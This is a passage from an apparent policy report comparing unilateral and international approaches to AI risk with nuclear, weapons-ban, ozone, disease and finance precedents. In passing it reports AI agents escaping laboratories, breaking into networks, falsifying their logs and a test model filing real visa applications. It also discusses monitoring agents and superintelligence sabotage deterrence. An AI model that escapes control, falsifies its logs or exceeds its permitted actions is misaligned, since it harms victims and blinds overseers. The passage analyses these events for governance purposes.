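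*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that chip controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. A delay is still useful because it gives defenders more time before the next dangerous open-weight model appears. It also means more time before a Chinese laboratory runs agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face. But the controls don't make that laboratory more careful, and they may make it less careful if it skips tests to catch up. They also do little about models that are already public, because those need few chips to run.

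### A technical lead and better defences

If the most careful country has the best AI, it can look for weak points in the world's software before anyone else has a model that can exploit them. Repairing a browser makes it safer for users in every country, against rogue agents as well as criminals. Nobody has to sign or verify anything. This is perhaps the most attractive national strategy, because even a country that refused to cooperate would benefit.

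The attacks of autumn 2026 are a rough test of what one country can do alone. American companies had the best models throughout, and selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview since April. Yet the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in November that attacks by people with AI agents had risen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

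These figures don't show that the lead was useless, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. In the British centre's view, good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. That partly supports sceptics of a treaty, since each organisation can improve its own security whatever other countries do. But it also counts against the claim that a leader can protect everybody else, because thousands of organisations had not put the existing protection in place.

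A country that leads in AI and wants to protect others must also let them use its best tools. In July the leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on it. The Bloomberg editors propose making those models widely available for finding and repairing flaws, with tighter controls on features that allow large attacks, such as unsupervised internet access. By contrast, the June directive denied the models to every foreigner, including hospitals and power companies in allied countries. A government can't both fully keep a model from its rivals and fully use it to help the rest of the world defend itself.

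Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes another use for the lead. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he wants the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority. This could work well for businesses and public agencies that now choose a Chinese model because it is free, but it would do little to stop an attacker, who can choose a less safe model.

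Biology is a more serious gap, because a lead of some months helps much less against an engineered disease than against a software flaw. A lead also has a drawback when the threat is rogue agents, because the leader's own laboratories run the world's most capable agents. The worst escape is therefore likely to start there unless the leader is also the most careful.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

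Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the most aggressive of the five instruments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a state that built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could use it to dominate its rivals or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals couldn't accept either result, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state can foresee this, none has a good reason to make the attempt. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

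Sabotage could begin with spying and with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the great powers can already do this, so the deterrent exists whether or not anyone plans it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough transparency that nobody attacks by mistake. They don't present deterrence as a complete policy, and they combine it with measures to keep chips and weights away from terrorists.

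For MAIM to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time. Unlike a nuclear test site, which is distinctive, a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look just like one that serves a chatbot. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on the race towards AI that equals people at most tasks. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would have to reach deep into a state's economic and military secrets. An important advance may also be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect.

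A related problem is deciding what AI progress should trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because everyone can tell when a bomb has gone off. AI improves in many small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A low threshold covers work that the leading companies already do every day, but with a high one, a rival may recognise the danger only after it has lost the ability to stop it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, expects the danger to be greatest when states are unsure what their rivals have and can easily miscalculate.

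Sabotage could also start a war. James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't undo the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a state that bombs a rival's data centre risks a nuclear reply to prevent dominance that nuclear weapons might have prevented anyway. Karl Mueller points out that hidden attacks, which look safer, are hard to deter by threatening punishment because the victim may not know who carried them out. He adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even a false belief that a rival is about to win could lead to an attack. Even if a strike destroys chips, the damage might not last, because the target may have copies of the weights elsewhere and its researchers still have their knowledge.

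MAIM is also a poor fit for both dangers. A threat can discourage a government from starting a reckless project, but it can't deter an accident like the one at OpenAI, where nobody decided to let agents out. Sabotage doesn't work against a leaked model either, because thousands of people may have the file. MAIM is also the least unilateral of the five, because it needs clear rules for escalation and enough transparency to prevent mistakes. Both require rivals to talk to each other, and probably to allow some kind of inspection. If the United States and China did that, they would already have a modest agreement.

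### What the five leave uncovered

Together, these measures could deal with most of the danger that arose in 2026. Better American rules would probably have prevented the July attack or ended it sooner, and better security would have stopped many of the autumn attacks. The measures also reinforce one another, since chip controls lengthen the lead and so give software companies more time to fix flaws before the next open model appears.

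Published model weights are the largest gap in what one country can do alone. If a company abroad releases a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the US government can't prevent the release, recall the copies or vaccinate everyone. It can delay the release by restricting access to chips, but after that it has to rely on the company or the company's government to withhold the weights.

Rogue agents from foreign laboratories are the other gap, and it will grow as those laboratories catch up. The United States can't make a Chinese developer test its sandboxes, monitor its agents or report when one escapes. If such an agent attacked an American hospital, better defences might protect the hospital. But officials who thought the attack was deliberate could retaliate against the wrong party and do more harm than the agent did.

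Acting alone would leave most countries at far greater risk than the United States, because they have only some of its policy tools. Australia can secure its websites and regulate companies that sell there, but it has no frontier laboratory to regulate, no advanced chips to withhold and no technical lead, and it can't credibly threaten a superpower's data centres. Even if the United States could accept the risks that remain after national action, countries like Australia would still need promises from the governments whose companies build the models.

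## The comparison with nuclear weapons control

Most of the world's governments have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and supporters of an AI agreement often cite this record. A single treaty in which rival powers limited their strongest weapons is enough to prove that such agreements are possible. The record can also suggest how to design an agreement, for example what inspectors should count. But it can't prove that a similar agreement would work for AI, because the nuclear agreements may have depended on something that AI lacks.

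In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the first attempts at nuclear control. They note that this history is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend focusing more on how people made decisions along the way than on the outcome.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer came from a report by a State Department committee and its consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power plants on fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its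 own plants around the world so no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb. But the Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start.

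Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse: countries would destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could still block the plan in the Security Council.

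Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb. Many American officials saw little reason to give up a monopoly they expected to last for years, though it ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to strike in a war.

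An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over the order of steps. If China had to disclose its data centres before the United States slowed down, Chinese officials could reasonably fear that it would take the information and then abandon the deal.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments then tried something more modest. In 1957 they founded the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon promised not to help others get one. The other members promised not to acquire any and to admit IAEA inspectors. In return they got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-armed members would negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

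Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, tells the treaty's history in the magazine Asterisk. At first it was weak. France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out, and inspectors saw only what countries chose to declare. It became stronger after two alarms:

- In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.
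- In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. It applies only to countries that accept it, and about 140 have.

Robichaud concludes that people who worry about AI shouldn't despair if the first rules look weak. This is fair, but the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strong, and open AI models catch up with closed ones within months.

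The treaty is also under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that this year's conference of members deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that six months later members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

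### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards work much like bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, the missing 2 kg may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so a 2 kg gap would be a reason to investigate but not yet a crisis.

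The method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing undetected, enough for ten bombs. So inspectors also put seals on containers, leave cameras running between visits, and wipe surfaces for traces of material that a country hasn't declared. The IAEA now relies on the kind of inspection that the 1946 report described as inadequate, as Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, points out in its account of the report.

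Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, although they couldn't tell from the count what the chips were computing. This kind of accounting wouldn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the developer's original in place. Nothing would be missing afterward, as it is when someone steals plutonium from a plant.

The IAEA is also a poor model for inspecting the countries that matter most for AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the agency's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers. The great powers kept their nuclear weapons and accepted much less inspection, but an AI inspectorate would have to begin with two of them, the United States and China.

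Even the countries that admitted inspectors gave away little information. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals almost nothing about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. An inspector who examined a leading AI company's models could learn much more.

### The hotline and limits on arsenals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The original hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. It needed no inspectors, and it didn't require trust, since each side remained free to lie. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the two governments used it to explain what their forces were doing.

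In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added another agreement, which is closer to the problem of rogue agents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, because the other side could mistake an accident for an attack. A rogue agent's actions could be mistaken for an attack in the same way. The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026.

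Limits on the weapons themselves came later. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, and the START treaty of 1991 required deep cuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that by then the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so an extra warhead was worth little. But the limits did not prevent an enormous arms race. According to Robichaud, the two countries still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired in February 2026.

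### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. The other four never built any. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

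There are several explanations for this, and Asterisk gives four:

- American and Soviet protection meant that many allies did not need a bomb of their own.
- Safeguards and suppliers' controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build.
- Countries that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.
- A norm against acquiring the bomb developed, and most governments came to see little value in having one.

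Robichaud suspects that the norm mattered most. About two dozen countries have some ability to build a bomb but haven't built one, and a lack of equipment can't easily explain why. But Iraq, Libya and Syria had secret programmes and never got a bomb, so obstacles and pressure must also have had some effect. The forecasters may also have exaggerated how many countries wanted nuclear weapons, in which case the treaty deserves less credit than its admirers give it.

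If nuclear weapons stayed rare mainly because governments did not want them, the comparison is discouraging for preventing leakage, since nearly every government wants capable AI. There is more reason for hope if controls were the main reason, provided that AI has something equally easy to control. Either way, the record is good evidence that a powerful technology does not always spread to everyone who could build it.

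### Nuclear weapons and AI, feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium for every bomb | Advanced chips, many for training a frontier model and far fewer for running it |
| Copying | Each new bomb takes new material | Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every industry |
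| Number of actors | Nine countries have bombs | Two or three countries build frontier models, but people in any country can run smaller ones |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Visibility of tests | Instruments abroad can detect an explosion | A test may leave no outward sign |
| Source of danger | Mostly a government's decision | A decision by a person or government, or an agent acting without permission |

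For leakage, the most important difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that models can be copied. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a leaked model is the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold nuclear designs and equipment to countries including Libya. But Khan's customers still had to enrich uranium, which takes years and requires equipment that other countries can intercept. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the finished product.

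For rogue agents, the more important difference from nuclear weapons is the source of the danger. A warhead does nothing until somebody launches or mishandles it, and fear of retaliation can deter a government from launching one. Retaliation can't deter an agent that no government has ordered to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect accidents to be harder to manage with AI because, unlike a bomb or a reactor, it is an intelligent system that adapts to its surroundings.

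Nuclear activity is easier to detect than AI activity, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days, whereas Australia did not know for almost three months that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. But outsiders could detect nuclear explosions and missiles much more easily than research, and South Africa built its bombs without other countries detecting the work.

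### Agreement between rivals

The best argument for the comparison is that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated without trusting each other. Serious negotiations on the NPT began in 1965, less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments had a selfish reason to agree, because every new nuclear state would have made the world harder for them to manage. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake.

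The United States and China could have a similar reason to keep others from getting the most dangerous AI, and they are well placed to do so. In 2024 they controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Chip production is also concentrated, which gives governments something physical to control.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks such rivals can never agree. But the NPT allowed the countries that negotiated it to keep their weapons. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let American and Chinese companies carry on as before while restricting everyone else. It would have done little about the break-ins of 2026, because nearly all of them began at American companies.

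### Objections to a non-proliferation model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can do without. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the article contends that nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

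The article somewhat overstates how scarce the nuclear inputs are. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium for a quick programme. Countries have mainly lacked the industrial capacity to turn uranium into bomb fuel, and chip production is a similar bottleneck. The chip controls have also kept Huawei far behind Nvidia, yet Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Chips are therefore easier to control than the article suggests, but controlling them achieves less than controlling plutonium does.

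The article's next objection is that AI is useful for almost everything, whereas nuclear technology has few uses apart from weapons and electricity. This is a strong argument against restricting AI in general, but a weaker one against rules for a small number of frontier models, which most users don't need. The article also asserts that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is true of the technology as a whole, but the claim is harder to make now that AI agents have broken into companies' networks.

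A country also doesn't acquire AI at a single moment, as it does its first bomb. The article gives this as another reason to reject the nuclear model, because there would be no obvious place for a treaty to draw the line. But the Soviet–American treaties limited quantities, and their ceilings were also partly arbitrary. Gradual progress may even make an imperfect treaty safer to sign, because minor cheating would bring only a small advantage. This would not hold if one breakthrough could give its owner a lasting advantage, which the article acknowledges might happen with superintelligence.

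Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use, while AI does not. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, but an AI model that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In practice the nuclear line is less sharp. The NPT allows members to enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a country can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. The objection also matters less for rogue agents, since an agent that escapes from a civilian laboratory is just as dangerous as one that escapes from a military laboratory.

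They also worry that AI belongs to private companies. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. But Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership, because governments often break treaties without being punished, whereas a company has to obey the law wherever it does business. Even countries with no leading AI developers can impose large fines on a foreign company. This advantage may disappear if governments take over frontier development.

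Klyman and Piliero's argument about copying is the hardest to answer. Governments can do so little about a model once its developer has published it that Klyman and Piliero would restrict what countries do with AI instead of trying to contain it. One of their precedents is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies restrained dangerous behaviour near each other's ships and gave warning of risky manoeuvres. They suggest that governments could give similar warning of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. These are good ideas for relations between governments, but such agreements would not bind a criminal with a downloaded model or a rogue agent.

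### Whether great powers give up powerful weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a broader claim that casts doubt on any agreement to limit AI development. They find no clear example of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. They examine several apparent exceptions. The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway. A 1967 treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit at a time when they had little military use there. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical.

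The pattern is real, but the claim is hard to disprove. If a great power gives up a weapon, one can nearly always say afterwards that the weapon was not very useful or was replaceable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also make the great powers look more secretive than they were. They list satellites and other remote methods as the only means of checking compliance with START, but the treaty also let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases. But those inspectors were counting finished weapons, which is much easier than checking research.

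If the claim is right, it is a strong argument against a permanent cap on AI capabilities. It is a weaker one against incident reports, safety tests or security standards, because none of these requires a country to give up AI. A government might also agree not to build systems it can't control if it could still build controllable ones, which would then be the substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers have learned to keep some kinds of system safe and gain little by building others. They don't know whether that future will arrive, and they warn that countries might keep taking risks as long as a more powerful system offers an advantage.

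They think the most feasible arrangement is one they call "NPT+". A few countries would have advanced AI, agree on norms for using it and compensate the rest, for example with access to models over the internet. They admit that this would not be enough if these countries kept racing one another.

### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea behind the 1946 report. A single international body would build the most advanced AI, and governments would stop anyone else from doing so by controlling the supply of chips. This might need less intrusive monitoring than a cap on national programmes, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had enough computing power to compete, rather than find out what each country was training. If countries feared that the body would turn against them, it could put its data centres where any great power could destroy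 them.

But a monopoly would concentrate enormous power, which one country or a group of countries might capture. It would also be harder to set up than in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. Now several companies in at least two countries would have to hand over their most valuable product. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a monopoly, and the history of the IAEA supports this.

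A monopoly would have mixed effects on the two dangers. With only one frontier laboratory, a highly capable agent could escape from fewer places, but that laboratory would run the world's most capable agents, and a mistake there could affect everyone. It would also hold the weights that spies most wanted to steal. A monopoly would do nothing about the open models that people have already downloaded.

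### Nuclear precedents for rogue agents

The most useful precedents for rogue agents concern accidents, not the spread of weapons. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires members to quickly notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. Negotiators needed only a few months, partly because the convention took no technology away from any country. A similar duty for AI would have required the United States to share what OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, if American law had required OpenAI to tell the government.

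Preventing escapes would require more than a duty to notify. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were under control, and the same is true of AI agents. By this reasoning, American and Chinese developers could share methods for isolating and monitoring agents, though some of those methods might also help a rival build better AI.

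### Nuclear precedents for leakage

The NPT and the suppliers' controls address a problem closer to leakage, and they suggest a possible bargain. Governments with frontier developers would promise to guard closed models and prevent the publication of dangerous ones. In return, other countries would get reliable access to hosted models, much as NPT members get help with nuclear power. Those countries might reasonably doubt that the access would last, given the American export directive of June 2026.

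Such a bargain would also be more fragile than the nuclear one. The NPT survived when Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb because neither event gave everyone else a bomb, whereas publishing a dangerous model would give everyone the model. Controls on chips and better protection of weights could still delay leaks, and the nuclear record gives some reason to think that governments could agree on these measures. It gives much less reason to expect that governments could contain a dangerous model for decades, as they have mostly done with the bomb.

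## Comparisons with disease control, weapons bans, the ozone treaty and finance

Companies and private users own most AI models, so agreements on hazards that ordinary people and businesses spread may be a better guide than the nuclear treaties. Governments have long experience with such agreements, including rules on disease outbreaks, bans on biological and chemical weapons, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and standards against money laundering.

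### Disease control

A government that hears of a foreign epidemic early can prepare its hospitals and trace travellers. But the warning has to come from the country with the outbreak, which may keep quiet to protect its trade and tourism. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to solve this with the International Health Regulations, which they rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. A government must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory and notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if one could become an international emergency. The WHO then decides, with advice from outside experts, whether the outbreak is an international emergency, and recommends what other countries should do.

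Few reported health events lead to a declared emergency. WHO (2023) counts 4,861 events and seven declared emergencies between 2007 and 2022, or about one emergency for every 700 events. The organisation may also use reports that don't come from governments. In an average month, its staff scan 60,000 pieces of information and narrow them down to about 35 new events.

The system performed badly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in late December 2019, and police reprimanded one of them for warning his colleagues. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from the national government. Chinese laboratories worked out the virus's genome within days, but it became public only on 11 January. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, and many governments still did little for weeks.

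An AI version of these rules could fail in similar ways. The 24 hours begin only when a government has assessed the event, so a government can assess slowly, or a local official can hide bad news from the capital, without missing the deadline. With AI, the developer usually has the information first, so a duty on governments to report to each other would also need a national duty on developers to report to their government. The United States has begun to create one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The instruction came after Anthropic admitted that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website when a practice form failed to load.

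Countries that report outbreaks can also be punished for it. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026) recommends the health regulations as a flawed but useful model for sharing information about AI-driven attacks, because countries can report outbreaks "without fear of ostracism or reprisal", but South Africa's experience suggests otherwise.

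Woods proposes that the G20 governments set up expert groups now, so that officials know one another before a crisis. She would go ahead even if the United States or China refused to join. This would cost little, but a group without the United States would lack information from the companies behind nearly all the known incidents. It would need something like the WHO's power to use unofficial reports, since victims and outside researchers have revealed some of the incidents.

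### AI risk as a pathogen

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues that commentators judge American and Chinese diplomacy on AI by the wrong precedent, the Cold War hotline. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, stay in known places and are controlled through chains of command, but most AI risk does not fit that description. Yang wanted the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi to produce an early-warning system. He writes that, by several accounts, the new incident channel amounts to an open line between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier.

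Yang illustrates how AI spreads with figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. Chinese models' share of its traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority by September. This is good evidence that the technology spreads beyond the control of any two governments, but it fits the pathogen analogy poorly because developers adopted those models by choice, which is not how a disease spreads.

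An agent that copies itself would fit the comparison with disease better, because it could spread without anyone deciding that it should. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe something close to this. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the July attack. Although this was a demonstration and not an actual outbreak, they have a point, because no developer could have stopped such a worm by switching off its own computers.

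The analogy with disease is weaker for the agents that caused trouble in 2026, because their developers could have shut them down at any time, which nobody can do with a disease. But some of the July agents falsified their logs, and a virus doesn't falsify medical records, so an AI early-warning system might need better evidence than a disease monitor does.

If a model leaked, a warning would help defenders prepare but would not remove any copies. The pathogen analogy is much more useful for deciding how to respond to rogue agents than for deciding who may have a model.

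### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2012). Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, explains that members also may not transfer them to anyone, but keep the right to exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

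The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts that non-aligned countries called for strict verification, but the negotiators put it off because of Cold War tensions. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept on-site inspection for either biological or chemical weapons (Cross 2021).

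The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that received other members' ratifications, yet it secretly expanded its weapons programme. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* gives estimates of 25,000 to 60,000 employees at the programme's height, and reports that the Soviet Union apparently decided to fill weapons with plague and smallpox. Much of what Western governments knew about the programme came from defectors.

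In May 1990 the United States and Britain protested to Moscow. The people running the programme wrote the Soviet denial, and one of their senior officials, later known as Ken Alibek, took it to the foreign ministry. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

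In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, because an honest report would have exposed a forbidden weapons programme. Any AI agreement that both bans a kind of system and requires governments to report escapes could face the same problem. A government secretly building the banned system would have a strong reason not to report its escape.

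The Soviet case is weaker evidence that countries break such promises in general. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and most members seem to have complied. Inspectors might also have missed the Soviet programme, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons.

Governments later tried to add verification, but seven years of talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. UnHerd (2022) attributes American resistance to private companies' worries after mutual inspections in the early 1990s. Dando and Whitby (2025), who had supported the talks from outside government, hope for another attempt but expect no rapid progress. AI companies would probably object for the same reason, since inspectors could take their valuable secrets too.

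### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that governments can sometimes overcome this objection. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. The treaty sorts chemicals by risk. Members may make substances such as sarin only in small quantities for purposes like research, and factories must declare larger amounts of chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Inspectors visit these factories under negotiated rules that let companies protect trade secrets. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

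By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, and Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent in 2018. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but governments have avoided using this power.

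Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of them, which require factories and storage, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a single vial. Training a frontier AI model, like producing chemical weapons, requires a large site and equipment that few companies make. A finished model is more like the vial, since its owner can make any number of copies from a single hidden one. The chemical weapons ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for rules on training, but the biological weapons ban is a discouraging one for promises not to keep or pass on dangerous weights.

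### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The OECD explains that CFC emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, so a country that acted alone would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production and use in steps, and they tightened the cuts as the science and substitutes improved.

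The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, so countries that stayed out lost more of their market each time another country joined. To make joining easier for poorer countries, it gave them extra time to comply and a fund to pay for new equipment. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty, and governments have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

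As an equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade measures, governments that control the supply of advanced chips could allow sales only to members of an AI agreement. This would put strong pressure on most countries but weak pressure on China, which already does without many American chips. Cheap access to hosted models, as in a nuclear-style bargain, could replace the treaty's fund for poorer countries.

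The largest difference between the ozone treaty and an AI agreement is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator works just as well without CFCs, and many AI users could make do with a safer or less capable model. But a government that wants the most powerful model for military or economic advantage has no substitute for it.

Violations of the ozone treaty can also be detected in the atmosphere, whereas a copied AI model leaves no trace that a distant instrument could measure. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No government had reported this production. China cracked down and emissions fell again. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, points out that the episode also exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

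### The Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering is close to a pure weakest-link problem. A criminal who can get money into the banks of one lax country can often send it on to banks in stricter ones. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of rich countries created in 1989, tackles this without a treaty. U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* describes the FATF's main instrument as a set of 40 recommendations for national laws and their enforcement. Experts from other countries review how well each country follows them, and the FATF publishes the names of those with serious gaps.

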